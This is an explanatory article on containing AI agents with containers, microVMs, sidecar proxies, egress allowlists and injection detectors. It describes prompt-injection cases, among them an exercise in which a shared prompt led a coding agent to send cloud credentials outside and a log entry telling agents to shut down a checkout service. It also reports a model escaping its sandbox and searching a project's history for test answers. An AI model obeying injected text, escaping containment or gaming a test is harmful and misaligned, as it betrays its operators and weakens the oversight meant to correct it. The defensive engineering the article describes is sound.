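# Sandboxing AI agents in containers, with sidecar controls for data leaks, prompt injection and access

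## What an agent in a container is exposed to, and what a sidecar does

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. It chooses a tool, such as a database query or a web search, receives the result, and acts again until it judges the task done. Ordinary software called the harness runs the loop and executes the tool calls. Agents read text written by strangers while holding credentials they can use, so many organisations run them in a sandbox, which is any environment that limits the files, networks and system functions a program can reach. The sandbox is often a container, and a helper called a sidecar often runs beside it to inspect, control or log the agent's traffic. This arrangement draws on a set of patterns for combining containers and on the "zero trust" approach to network security, neither of which was developed with language models in mind.

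### The agent loop

Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, adopt the programmer Simon Willison's definition, on which an agent is a language model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal, and they write the loop out as a short algorithm. The harness starts a list of messages with two entries: a system prompt, which holds standing instructions, tool descriptions and any stored memory, and the user's request. It passes the whole list to the model and appends the reply. If the reply asks for a tool call, the harness runs the tool and appends the result as well. Then it passes the longer list back to the model. If M(t) is the list at step t, x(t) the model's reply to it and r(t) the result of the tool call, then

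M(t+1) = M(t) + x(t) + r(t),

where the plus sign means "followed by". The loop stops when the model signals that it has finished or when it reaches a maximum number of steps. In their worked example a user wants next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. The model calls a weather service, the forecast lands in the list, and the next reply, a call that writes the file, depends on what the forecast contained.

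The security trouble starts with the term r(t), because the model's next action depends on everything in the list, including tool results. Those results also stay in the list. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent begins each new prompt with an exact copy of the previous one, which lets the servers reuse earlier computation. A sentence that enters at the third tool call is therefore still in the prompt at the thirtieth, unless the harness has condensed the conversation in between. A single turn can include hundreds of calls.

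In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, Podala Narasimha (2026) argues that when an agent manages computer clusters, a log line or ticket it reads can become a command that it carries out with its own credentials. He adds that two other properties of agents make this worse. An agent picks its tools and their arguments at run time, so nobody can review its behaviour beforehand as they would review code. Many agents also keep memory across sessions, so hostile text can remain there after the task that introduced it has ended.

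A language model cannot guarantee that it will treat material only as data and never as instructions, argues David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, because it only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. Databases can offer this guarantee. An attacker can sometimes smuggle a database command into a web form, but programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which ensure that the database engine never interprets the input as an instruction. Developers can train a model to give some text priority, and OpenAI's interface attaches a role to each message that indicates how much weight it should carry, but neither measure strictly separates instructions from data. Pirch and colleagues examined four popular open-source agents, including one built with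 security as a main aim and another wrapped in a protective runtime, and found that all four feed trusted and untrusted data into the same context.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the instructions arrive as the user's own input and indirect when they arrive in content the agent reads, such as a web page, an email or a file. Chhabra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Security*, distinguish the two by attacker, who is the end user in the direct case and the owner or supplier of the third-party content in the indirect case. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the indirect form to the literature in *Not what you've signed up for*, demonstrating it against Microsoft's Bing chat and against code-completion tools. Text on a web page, even if invisible to a human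 reader, could steer the model once it read the page. The attacker didn't need access to the victim's system and only had to put text where the model would later read it.

Direct and indirect prompt injection overlap. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, written by the company's engineers about their own agents, describes an internal exercise in February 2026. A researcher sent an employee what looked like a colleague's ordinary request to run a prompt. The employee ran it in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and in 24 of 25 attempts the agent read cloud credentials from the machine and sent them to an outside address. The engineers class this as direct injection because the instructions came through the user. Greshake and colleagues had listed the same trick, in which the user unwittingly enters the attacker's text, as a way to deliver indirect injection. Under either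 label, the defences inside the model looked for departures from what the user wanted, and here the request came from the user. All 25 attempts used the same prompt, so the result is not a general success rate, but it does show that a well-meaning user can pass on an attacker's instructions.

Long before language models, security engineers called the underlying fault a confused deputy, meaning a program with legitimate authority that someone tricks into using that authority on their behalf. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. A compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. The billing file was in the same directory. A user who had learned the billing file's name gave it to the compiler as the destination for some debugging output. The operating system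 allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler destroyed the billing records. Hardy could not find the faulty line of code. The compiler had authority from two sources and no way to specify which one it was using for which file.

An agent fits the description closely. Its operator gives it credentials, and it takes requests from anyone who can get text into its input. Podala Narasimha describes the problem in a Kubernetes cluster, where the agent acts with its own broad account when it should use the permissions of the person who asked. David C goes further and calls language models "inherently confusable". Hardy's compiler could be fixed, but David C thinks a language model can't be. He therefore advises designers to limit what a successful injection can do, and not to use a language model for the job if the remaining risk is still too high.

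### Containers and sidecars

A container is a set of processes with its own view of the system's files, processes and network settings. It shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with everything else on the machine, so one kernel vulnerability can be enough to let a program escape. Stronger forms of isolation give each workload its own kernel. Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system for running containers across many machines, groups them into pods. *The Distributed System ToolKit* (Kubernetes, 2015) defines a pod as containers that share resources such as file systems and an IP address, and already uses the word "sidecar" for a container that extends the main one.

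The standard reference for the pattern, *Design patterns for container-based distributed systems* (Burns and Oppenheimer, 2016), came a year later from two Google engineers. It describes a web server paired with a "logsaver" that collects the server's logs from the local disk and streams them to central storage. Burns and Oppenheimer separated the two for engineering reasons: different teams can build and test them, many applications can reuse the same helper, and operators can upgrade it on its own. They treated a container that relays the main program's network traffic as a different pattern, the "ambassador". Today's security sidecar combines the two patterns. Kubernetes (2025) attributes the change in usage to service meshes such as Istio and Linkerd, which put a relay, or proxy, beside every service to manage and secure the traffic between services.

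Burns and Oppenheimer count it as an advantage of sidecars that a web server keeps serving when its log saver fails. A sidecar that guards an agent needs the opposite default, because an agent that keeps working after its traffic inspector fails sends traffic that nobody has inspected. According to Kubernetes' current documentation, *Sidecar Containers*, a sidecar shares network and storage namespaces with the main container. This puts it in a good position to handle the agent's traffic, but has the drawback of placing it nearer to the agent than a guard outside the pod would be.

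The term "sidecar" describes where a container runs, and different sidecars do different jobs. vArmor, an open-source tool, places a proxy in the agent's pod that permits or refuses outgoing connections and logs them. Red Hat's *Zero trust AI agents on Kubernetes* describes a platform that automatically adds two sidecars to each agent pod. One obtains and renews a certificate that proves the workload's identity, and the other registers the agent so that it can get short-lived, narrowly scoped access tokens. Neither sidecar reads the agent's messages for hostile text.

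Egress is network traffic leaving the sandbox. The simplest control a sidecar can apply to it is an allowlist, which permits traffic only to listed destinations. Data-loss prevention (DLP) also scans the contents of outgoing data for material that must not leave, such as keys or customer records.

A sandbox restricts only what runs inside it. Bolin notes that the sandbox in OpenAI's Codex applies to the built-in tool that runs shell commands. Tools that a user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits. These include tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard by which agents discover and call external tools. An agent that cannot access any files on its host may therefore still be able to empty a mailbox through a connected tool.

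### Zero trust

Older network defences put a firewall at the edge and gave broad access to those inside it, whereas zero trust grants no access merely for being inside. The idea goes back at least to the Jericho Forum, which argued in 2004 against relying on network location. John Kindervag, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, later coined the term. Engineers usually cite the definition from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) describes concepts for making accurate, least-privilege decisions on each request, assuming an attacker is already in the network. A policy decision point determines whether to allow the request, and a policy enforcement point opens or closes the connection accordingly.

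Rose and colleagues explain the aim of zero trust with an airport analogy. All passengers and staff in the boarding area count as trusted because they have passed the security checkpoint. Zero trust moves the checkpoint closer to whatever needs protecting, so that the trusted area behind it shrinks. An agent therefore doesn't get access to the customer database just because it runs in the company's own cluster, and permission to read one resource doesn't extend to another.

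### Three sources of harm

Engineers at Anthropic sort the risks of agents by where the harm starts. A user may misuse the agent, maliciously or carelessly, for example by asking it to bypass an annoying check or run a destructive command the user does not understand. The model may take a harmful action that nobody asked for. An outside attacker may reach the agent through its tools, files or network, using prompt injection or a conventional attack on the software around the model.

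They give examples of misbehaviour from their own models. Claude escaped a sandbox to complete a task, and searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test. They expect better models to make fewer blunders but also to be better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down, so improving the model does not by itself reduce this risk. Podala Narasimha's threat model also includes failures that involve no adversary. He thinks runaway loops, such as an agent repeatedly restarting the same service, are the most likely harm in practice, though he gives no measurements to support that ranking.

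Sorting risks by cause helps show which ones a control addresses. A detector (a classifier or model, separate from the agent's own, that flags suspected injections) helps against an outside attacker but does little about a model that goes wrong unprompted. Keeping credentials out of the sandbox helps against all three causes, because the agent cannot leak credentials it doesn't have.

### A support agent, step by step

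Suppose an online shop runs a customer-support agent in a Kubernetes pod with a proxy sidecar. The agent has tools to read tickets, query the customer database, fetch web pages and send email. A customer writes that a parcel never arrived, although the tracking page lists it as delivered. Even though everyone involved is honest, the request passes many points where a control could be applied.

1. The harness adds the ticket to the message list. A detector could scan the text here, and the harness could mark it as a customer's words. If an attacker had written the ticket, this is where a direct injection would enter.

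2. The harness sends the list to the model, which in most deployments runs on another company's servers. That is egress too, and the allowlist has to permit it. The available control is to keep out of the list whatever the task does not need.

3. The model asks for the customer's order. The call goes to a tool server, which holds the database password so that the agent does not have to. Here a policy check can ask which agent is calling, for which customer, and for which records. It has to look at the arguments, because one order and the whole customer table may be a single tool call apart.

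4. The record comes back. The tool server can remove card numbers and other details before the model sees them.

5. The model asks for the carrier's tracking page. The sidecar compares the destination with the allowlist. It may also examine the address requested, since a web address can itself carry data out.

6. The page comes back, and its text is by neither the shop nor the customer. An indirect injection would enter here, so the sidecar can inspect the page before the harness appends it. Anthropic routes tool calls in two of its products through proxies that can do this, and accepts the delay for a practical reason: after a poisoned result has steered an agent into sending data away, the log shows only a successful, authorised call.

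7. The model writes a reply and calls the email tool. A policy check can compare the recipient with the address on the ticket, a DLP scan can search the body for other people's records, and a rule can hold unusual messages for a human.

8. The model reports that it has finished, and the harness ends the loop. A log that ties the ticket, the model's replies and the tool calls together lets someone reconstruct what happened.

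The container surrounds all eight steps and limits the files and system functions within reach if the harness or anything else in it goes wrong. If an attacker puts an instruction on the tracking page, the agent may still read a record and send an email with the same tools and valid credentials, but the record may be about a different customer or the email may go to a different address.

Designers disagree about which of these points to rely on most. Some would enclose the agent, because it cannot misuse a secret or destination it cannot reach, whatever it has read. Others would inspect its traffic to block hostile text coming in and customer records going out. Advocates of zero trust would verify each request, so that the database and the mail server act only for a known agent with permission for that particular action. Still others would limit what untrusted text can influence by separating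 the part of the system that reads it from the part that decides what to do.

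## The case for enclosing the agent and limiting what it can reach

Designers who favour enclosing the agent start by assuming that an attacker already controls it. Podala Narasimha writes that "the model is not a security boundary", and his threat model assumes that after a successful injection the attacker chooses every tool call and argument. A control counts as a guarantee only if it still works in that situation. System prompts and input classifiers don't qualify, because they only make misbehaviour less likely, and attackers can look for the cases they miss. He trusts the kernel, the policy engines and the gateway in front of the tools, but not the model, the agent's process or any code the agent writes.

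Anthropic's engineers came to a similar view while building products. They divide the risk of an agent into the chance of a failure and the damage it could do, which they call the blast radius. Training and safeguards have reduced the chance, but the blast radius grows with every permission the agent gets. On one prompt-injection benchmark, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts, and in 5–6% of cases when they could adapt over 100 attempts. An agent that reads thousands of tickets gives an attacker many attempts, but even a successful attack can't reach a file that isn't in the sandbox.

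Enclosure can also allow an agent more autonomy. Anthropic publishes a container configuration for Claude Code so that the agent can run unattended, without asking for approval at each step. Both the company and Podala Narasimha want the outer limits to hold when defences inside the model fail, and neither proposes to give up those defences.

### The isolation ladder

A program that an agent starts on an ordinary machine can normally read, change and send whatever its user can. Stronger isolation removes more of that access and reduces what the program shares with the host.

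The lowest rung is the hardened container. Linux features called namespaces give the container its separate view of the system. Control groups, or cgroups, cap memory, processor time and the number of processes, so a runaway program cannot exhaust the host. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*, a guide for operators, adds several settings on top:

- Dropping capabilities removes the separate powers into which Linux divides an administrator's authority, such as the power to reconfigure the network.
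- A seccomp filter refuses chosen system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the kernel. Docker, the best-known container tool, blocks about 44 of them by default, and a custom filter can block more.
- A read-only root file system stops the agent from altering its own software or leaving something behind for the next session. It gets a scratch directory in memory, which disappears when the container stops.
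- Running as an ordinary user, with a ban on gaining privileges later, closes some common routes to administrator rights.

The operator also decides which host directories to make visible to the agent. Read-only access protects a directory from changes but doesn't keep its contents secret, and code folders often hold keys in configuration files. The guide therefore suggests copying in only the source files the agent needs. Even with this hardening, every system call the filter permits goes to the host's kernel, so an agent could still escape through a kernel flaw.

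Landlock, a feature of the Linux kernel, works at about the same level without a container. It lets a process with no administrator rights give up access to file paths and network ports, for itself and for every process it starts. Apple's Seatbelt does a similar job on macOS. Both suit a developer's laptop because they need no container image. The host's kernel enforces their rules, so both depend entirely on it.

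gVisor puts a second kernel in between. As gVisor's *Security Model* explains, a program called the Sentry intercepts each system call and answers it with its own implementation, passing none straight through. The Sentry may make only a small set of calls to the host. It cannot create host network sockets unless the operator turns on host networking, and it can open host files itself only when a setting called directfs is on. A helper process called the Gofer manages the container's files for it. gVisor's introduction to the design calls the Gofer a sidecar, with slightly more trust and privilege than the sandbox itself. An attacker therefore has to break the Sentry first, and then find a bug that the Sentry's few permitted calls can reach. The sandbox still shares the processor with the host and relies on the host's cgroups against resource exhaustion. It offers little protection against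 side channels, which leak data through shared hardware, for instance through timing.

gVisor's cost depends on the work. Anthropic's guide gives almost no slowdown for pure computation, a factor of about two for simple system calls, and a factor of 10 to 200 for programs that open and close files heavily. An agent that spends most of its time waiting for a model hardly notices. *Caging the Agents*, which describes a healthcare deployment on Kubernetes, is a case in point: *Caging the Agents* (2026) reports 2 to 5 milliseconds of extra delay for each new connection, while the model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to answer.

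The strongest level of isolation gives the workload its own kernel inside a small virtual machine, or microVM. The hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, uses processor features to separate the workload from the host. Kata Containers runs each Kubernetes pod in a microVM. Amazon uses Firecracker for its Lambda and Fargate services, and E2B and Vercel use it for their hosted agent sandboxes. Firecracker can start a microVM in under 125 milliseconds because it leaves out most of the emulated hardware. According to *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a microVM sandbox for coding agents on macOS, the agent cannot reach the host's kernel at all. An attacker would have to break out through the virtual machine monitor, the program that emulates the machine's hardware.

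Whether a microVM isolates an agent better than gVisor is open to dispute. gVisor's developers point out that device emulation code can be more complex than a system call, and that its bugs are just as dangerous. They warn against assuming that virtualisation hardware makes a system safer by itself. Anthropic's guide rates both gVisor and virtual machines "excellent" if the operator sets them up correctly. *SideKernel* leaves open even whether a microVM is safer than Seatbelt, because that depends on the threat model. Moving from a plain container to either gVisor or a microVM is easier to justify than switching between the two.

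A Red Hat test in July 2026 shows that a separate kernel can contain an exploit without preventing a data leak. Engineers ran the same coding agent in three pods, one with Kata, which provides the separate kernel, one with OpenShell, an NVIDIA runtime that filters the agent's traffic and files, and one with both. In each pod, they ran a command that sent secrets to an outside server and a live exploit for a 2026 kernel flaw that lets one container corrupt memory it shares with others. Kata alone stopped the exploit but not the leak. OpenShell alone stopped the leak, but the exploit compromised the host. Only the pod with both layers stopped both attacks. Because the test used a single command and a single exploit, it shows that the layers can stop different attacks but doesn't measure how often either would work.

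### Leaving only one way out

A virtual machine does not filter traffic, so the enclosure also needs a component that checks outgoing traffic against an allowlist. This works only if all traffic passes through that component. Setting environment variables that specify a proxy is a weak way to ensure this. Most common tools use these variables, but according to Anthropic's guide, some programs connect directly, as the standard fetch function in Node.js does by default. Code under an attacker's control can also ignore the variables.

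The stronger way is to remove every other route, so a program that tries to skip the proxy has nothing to connect to. In a container, the operator switches networking off and mounts a Unix socket (a connection point for programs on the same machine) that leads to the proxy outside. A microVM gets no external network interface and reaches the proxy through a virtual socket to the host.

On Kubernetes, the operator starts with a policy that denies all traffic, then adds exceptions. Podala Narasimha's sample policy lets the agent's pod reach the cluster's DNS service (which turns host names into addresses), the tool gateway and one model endpoint. The pod has no route to the cluster's control interface, so every change has to go through tool servers behind the gateway. Pods that run generated code typically get no outside access.

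The exceptions must list hosts by name, because cloud services keep changing their IP addresses. Kubernetes' standard network policies work on addresses, so operators need an extension such as Cilium or a cloud provider's equivalent. The sample policy permits DNS lookups for any name. A lookup can carry a little data in the name, so a strict deployment would restrict lookups too.

If a proxy filters by host name without decrypting traffic, it can check only the name that the client declares. Anthropic's guide warns that code in the sandbox may be able to use a listed name to reach an unlisted host. Decrypting the traffic lets the proxy check the whole request, but it also gives the proxy access to everything the agent sends. The agent's environment must also trust the proxy's certificate, which the operator then has to manage.

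### Where to put the guard

The component that applies these rules can run beside the agent, in a shared service, in the host's kernel or on a separate machine. Its location affects what it can check and what would defeat it.

| Position | What it can check | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Sidecar in the agent's pod | One agent's connections, and their contents if it decrypts them | An exploit against the kernel it shares with the agent, or a direct route past it |
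| Shared gateway | Tool calls and their arguments, for many agents | Any route around it; a fault in it affects every agent |
| Monitor in the host's kernel | Files opened, programs started, connections made | An exploit against that kernel, or a sandbox with a kernel of its own |
| Separate virtual machine or hardware | Whatever crosses the boundary | A flaw in the hypervisor, the firmware or the guard's own software |

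The sidecar's weakness is that it shares a pod with the agent. Kubernetes applies network policies to whole pods, so a rule that allows outbound traffic from the sidecar also allows it from the agent, unless something inside the pod redirects the agent's traffic. Kata doesn't separate the two either, because it puts the entire pod in one virtual machine, where the agent and sidecar share the guest kernel. An exploit against that kernel would disable the sidecar while leaving the host intact.

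A gateway in another pod avoids this problem and makes the agent easier to stop. Podala Narasimha argues that if the agent can act only through the gateway, revoking its identity there stops it even while its pod keeps running. The gateway cannot detect what happens inside the sandbox, so he adds a monitor based on eBPF, a Linux facility for running small, checked programs in the kernel. One such monitor, Tetragon, can kill a process as soon as it tries to open a credential file.

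Strong isolation makes an agent harder to monitor from outside. When Anthropic put an agent in a virtual machine on users' desktops, corporate security teams asked why their endpoint detection software could not see inside. Anthropic could offer them event logs after the fact, but not live monitoring. A monitor in the host's kernel could not see inside a Kata pod either, and gVisor handles a program's system calls before they reach that kernel. Podala Narasimha applies Tetragon to sandboxes that run under gVisor or Kata but reports no test of the combination, so Tetragon may catch less than he expects.

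Guards on a separate machine stay in place even if an attacker gains full control inside the sandbox. In *Tracekit Box* (2026), the agent's microVM holds only placeholders for its credentials, and a proxy on the host inserts the real ones into requests to approved hosts. NVIDIA (2026) extends the idea to hardware with a reference design that uses both software and a separate chip for enforcement.

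### NVIDIA OpenShell

OpenShell combines several of these positions. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenShell's four components (a gateway, a supervisor, a broker and a compute driver) and then adapts them to a stronger design. An agent starts and makes a connection as follows.

1. The user gives the gateway a policy and the credentials the agent may use. The gateway is the only component that users talk to.

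2. The compute driver deploys a sandbox and a supervisor in separate runtimes, for example two containers. It also installs an outer fence, which closes every network path from the sandbox except the channel to the supervisor.

3. Inside the sandbox, the broker, a small process without special privileges, starts the agent as its child. Landlock rules limit the files the agent can touch, and a seccomp filter traps every call it makes to use the network.

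4. When the agent tries to open a connection, the broker forwards the request to the supervisor, which compares it with the policy.

5. If the policy allows the connection, the supervisor adds the credential, opens the real connection itself and relays the data.

The enclosure matters most if an attacker takes over the broker. The traps inside the sandbox are then useless, but the only network path still leads to the supervisor. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell*, the supervisor can allow reads and block writes through the same service if it can interpret the protocol. NVIDIA also supplies a policy prover, which uses formal logic to check whether a policy's permissions stay within bounds set by the operator. If they don't, the prover gives a specific example of an action that the policy allows but the bounds forbid. This helps with a common problem with allowlists, which is that people grant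 more access than they intended.

NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works*, an earlier description, places the supervisor inside every sandbox, where it launched the agent as a restricted child process. Red Hat pointed out that the supervisor and proxy shared a kernel with the workload, so a kernel exploit could corrupt them as well as bypass them. The current design moves the supervisor outside the agent's workload and enforces policy from there. If the compute driver uses two containers on one host, though, the supervisor and the sandbox still share that host's kernel. The strength of the separation therefore depends on the runtimes the operator chooses. Abdollahi and colleagues address this by giving each side its own hardware-protected virtual machine.

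### Seven layers on a cluster

Podala Narasimha builds the enclosure for a whole Kubernetes cluster from seven layers. The first two cover the agent's identity and its permissions in the cluster. The third runs generated code under gVisor or Kata, in a fresh sandbox for each session, and the fourth restricts the network. The fifth, the tool gateway, checks the arguments of each call and quarantines a tool server whose description has changed since its approval. The sixth keeps secrets out of the model's context and removes sensitive data from logs before the agent reads them. The seventh monitors for problems at run time. Human approvals and spending limits apply across all seven layers.

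The layers overlap on purpose. In one of his walkthroughs, an attacker writes an instruction into a log, telling any agent that reads it to shut down a shop's checkout service by reducing it to zero copies. A separate reader agent that cannot make changes summarises the log, so the instruction reaches the planning agent only as quoted text. If the planner proposes the change anyway, the gateway blocks it. If someone has misconfigured the gateway, the cluster's control interface rejects the change under its own rule. The gateway decides with more context, but an agent cannot bypass the control interface even with a stolen token.

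The evidence for the framework is analytical. The paper maps ten kinds of threat to the layers and finds that at least two layers cover each threat, but it reports no attack rates or delays. It proposes the most important experiment, switching off the upper layers one by one to see whether each lower layer stops the harm alone. Until someone runs it, the independence of the layers is a design goal. The paper also concedes that so many policies can become inconsistent, which means operators have to test whether they still agree.

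By his account, as of late 2026 Google offers a managed sandbox for agents based on gVisor, and Microsoft offers one based on Kata. Amazon's managed Kubernetes service has neither, and its built-in network policies cannot filter by host name. Amazon's customers have to install and patch the isolation software themselves, so a small team might give up on the stronger levels of isolation.

### Three enclosures at one company

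Anthropic's products show how the right level of isolation depends on the user. claude.ai runs code in a gVisor container on the company's servers, with a file system that lasts for one session. The user's computer is never at risk, so before launch Anthropic focused on protecting its own infrastructure and isolating customers from one another. This setup makes the agent less useful, because it has no lasting workspace and can't access the user's own files.

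Claude Code needs to write files, run shell commands and connect to the network. Anthropic first had it ask permission each time, reasoning that developers could judge such requests. Users approved about 93% of them and paid less attention as the requests piled up. The company then added an operating-system sandbox, using Seatbelt on macOS and a tool called bubblewrap on Linux. The sandbox lets the agent read files freely but write only in the project's workspace, and it blocks network access by default. Permission requests fell by 84%.

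This sandbox has two weak points. First, a privileged process outside it decides whether each command runs inside, and a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's approval can let a command run unsandboxed. Second, the sandbox must be in place before hostile input arrives. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three flaws in which Claude Code processed a project's configuration before the user had agreed to trust the folder. Anthropic fixed them by delaying that processing until the user consents.

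Claude Cowork is for office workers, whom Anthropic does not expect to judge shell commands. It runs code in a full virtual machine on the user's desktop. The machine can access only the folders the user selects, and the user's credentials stay outside it. A folder can be read-only, writable, or writable without permission to delete. At first the agent loop also ran inside the machine, where no component had the authority to grant an exception, but if the machine failed to start, the whole product stopped working. Anthropic moved the loop outside and left code execution inside. It judges the loss of security minimal because the virtual machine still confines the code. It also moved locally installed tool servers outside, so these now need the same trust as any other software on the computer.

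Anthropic reports that widely used isolation software has been dependable across all three products. The failure was in a proxy the company wrote itself, which let data leave through an approved domain. Operators who build a custom sidecar therefore have reason to review it before comparing gVisor and Kata.

### Smaller enclosures for tools and commands

An operator can also enclose the parts of an agent separately. Tools are an obvious candidate because local MCP servers often run with all the privileges of the agent that started them. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) puts each server in its own container with a manifest, a short file that lists the kinds of access the server needs, much as a phone app declares its permissions. The server starts with no access. When it runs, the user approves specific directories, variables and web addresses, but only for the kinds of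 access listed in the manifest.

Few server developers have written such manifests, so the researchers had language models generate them from the source code of 296 popular servers. For 48 of these, they compared the generated manifests with ones written by hand, and 787 of 816 entries matched. Most of the 29 mismatches were missing permissions, which would keep a server from working properly. Six were unnecessary permissions, which would give a server more access than it needs. The researchers also sent manifests to the developers of 96 servers. Seventeen accepted the manifest, four rejected it, four were still discussing it and 71 did not reply, so the reported accuracy of 80.9% rests on a small base.

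The attack tests show what the containers can and can't stop. When the researchers blocked network access for a server built to steal a private key, it could read the key but not send it. Once they restricted its file access, it could not read the key at all. Of four malicious or vulnerable servers from a public collection, AgentBound stopped the two that contacted an unapproved address. It did not stop a database injection, because the server was allowed to use the database. It also did not stop a clock tool whose description contained instructions for the model to redirect payments made with a different tool. Among ten other servers from a security challenge, it stopped all the attacks in six, some in a seventh, and none in the other three. An attack that stays within the declared permissions looks like normal use, a limit that Bühler and colleagues call the semantic gap.

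The containers added roughly 90 to 430 milliseconds to server startup and less than a millisecond to each later operation. AgentBound installs the server's package before it applies the network limits, so code that runs during installation isn't subject to them.

Even a delay of a few hundred milliseconds adds up when an agent launches many short commands. Wang and Zheng (2026) built *Sandlock*, a lighter enclosure for individual commands. The kernel uses Landlock and seccomp to enforce rules that can be set in advance, such as which directories a command may read. A supervisor outside the sandbox handles only decisions that depend on what the command does, such as which server it tries to contact. The supervisor looks up the permitted host names once at the start and restricts the command to those addresses, so an attacker cannot redirect the command later by changing where an approved name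 points.

Sandlock adds about 5 milliseconds to the start of a command. A trivial command took about 44 times as long from start to finish in Docker as in Sandlock. The database program Redis ran at nearly full speed in Sandlock and at about 76% of full speed in Docker. In ten checks, the sandbox allowed what the policy permitted and refused or stopped the rest, including reads outside the granted directories, connections to unlisted hosts and excessive memory use. These checks confirm that the rules work as written, but they don't include an attacker trying to break the sandbox. Wang and Zheng also exclude kernel vulnerabilities from their threat model. They recommend a microVM for running hostile code from many customers on one machine.

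Speed makes it practical to split a task into stages with different permissions. Sandlock can do this so that no stage has access to both private files and the network. The stages still pass data through a pipe, however, and a compromised stage can write anything to it.

### The support agent on the ladder

The online shop's support agent runs no generated code, so a hardened container suits it well. The container has a read-only file system and no shell, and it allows egress only to the model's endpoint, the tool servers and the carriers' websites. gVisor or Kata would protect the shop's other pods if an attacker compromised the harness, perhaps through a flaw in the software that parses web pages. A coding agent gains more from this stronger isolation because it routinely runs unfamiliar commands.

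No level of isolation stops a hostile tracking page from making the agent email another customer's record to a stranger, because the database and the mail server are outside the sandbox and receive well-formed requests from an agent that is allowed to make them. Podala Narasimha lists similar risks that remain under his seven layers. An agent may restart a service at the wrong moment, using permission it legitimately has. An injected agent may write a misleading summary or propose a subtly harmful code change. Stronger hardware doesn't help here, and Abdollahi and colleagues exclude the misuse of authorised remote services from their design's guarantees.

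Podala Narasimha falls back on human review for harmful actions that policy permits, and he acknowledges that it causes delay and approval fatigue. The 93% approval rate in Claude Code suggests that the fatigue is serious. The shop could instead restrict the agent's email tool to replying to the address on the ticket. The agent could then email no one else, whatever it had read, but the tool would still send another customer's record to an attacker who had opened the ticket.

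## The case for inspecting what enters and leaves

An attacker who opens a support ticket might get the AI agent handling it to email them another customer's record. The agent is allowed to use email and to write to that person, so the only violation is in the email's contents. Designers who favour inspection therefore scan the text the agent receives for prompt injection and the text it sends with data loss prevention (DLP) tools.

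The best argument for inspecting tool results is that the moment before a poisoned result reaches the model may be the last good chance to notice it, since the log of a successful attack may show nothing amiss. Vetting the tool in advance does not remove the need for inspection. Anthropic's engineers point out that a connector to the code-hosting site GitHub can pass its malware checks and still load a poisoned project description into the model's context. A tool that runs on someone else's servers can also change after the operator has approved it. The engineers want results from networked tools scanned the same way as web pages, though they concede that the scan will miss some attacks.

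Scanners are also easy to add because they need no change to the agent's model. An operator who rents the model from another company can still use them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past every detector they tested by tailoring their attacks to it, but they still call detectors easy to deploy and useful against unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. One such attack is pasting the same well-known phrases into thousands of web pages.

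Inspection can be added to a sandbox. Winninger (2026), in *Steerability via constraints*, sketches a virtual machine with two proxies. One restricts outbound traffic to an allowlist, and the other passes every message to and from the model through an injection detector. Winninger rates NVIDIA's OpenShell above this prototype in everything except the inspection of message content, and suggests adding the detector to OpenShell. The paper does not measure how well the detector works.

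### How injection detectors work

The simplest detectors check text against pattern rules, which are expressions written to match the wording of known attacks, and report which rules match. Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, ran the rules of prompt-shield, an open-source detector, against 8,276 attacks from three collections not used in its design. The rules caught 64.0%, 55.2% and 85.2% of the attacks in the three collections. They caught about 92% of attacks that openly told the model to drop its instructions, but only 35–45% of subtle indirect injections that lacked such wording. An instruction on the tracking page that reads like an ordinary step in handling a lost parcel would be one of these subtle injections.

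A fine-tuned classifier can recognise attacks whose wording nobody has listed. Developers train a small language model, usually a version of the open model DeBERTa, on labelled examples of attacks and harmless text. The classifier gives each passage a score, and a threshold turns the score into a label.

Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* describes one such classifier, which supports only English. The company trained it on about twenty public datasets, plus injections it wrote using research papers, security competitions and user feedback. On 20,000 prompts from other datasets, the classifier caught 99.74% of injections, 91.59% of the prompts it flagged were injections, and its overall accuracy was 95.25%. These figures imply that about half the prompts were injections and that the classifier flagged roughly 9% of the harmless ones.

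Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* describes a classifier that targets only text that explicitly tries to override earlier instructions. The previous version had a separate label for text that might make a model follow instructions by accident, but Meta found that category too broad to be useful. The training data combine public datasets of web text, user prompts and attacks with synthetic injections and examples from attacks on earlier versions. On a private English test of jailbreaks, which are attempts to override a model's safety features, the classifier caught 97.5% at a false-alarm rate of 1%, compared with 21.2% for its predecessor.

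Jailbreak tests are a poor measure of how well a classifier handles poisoned tool results, so Meta also tested its classifier on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, travel, messaging and office tasks while reading planted injections. Meta's classifier prevented 81.2% of attacks at a setting that reduced the agent's usefulness by 3%. Protect AI's classifier prevented 22.2% with the same reduction in usefulness.

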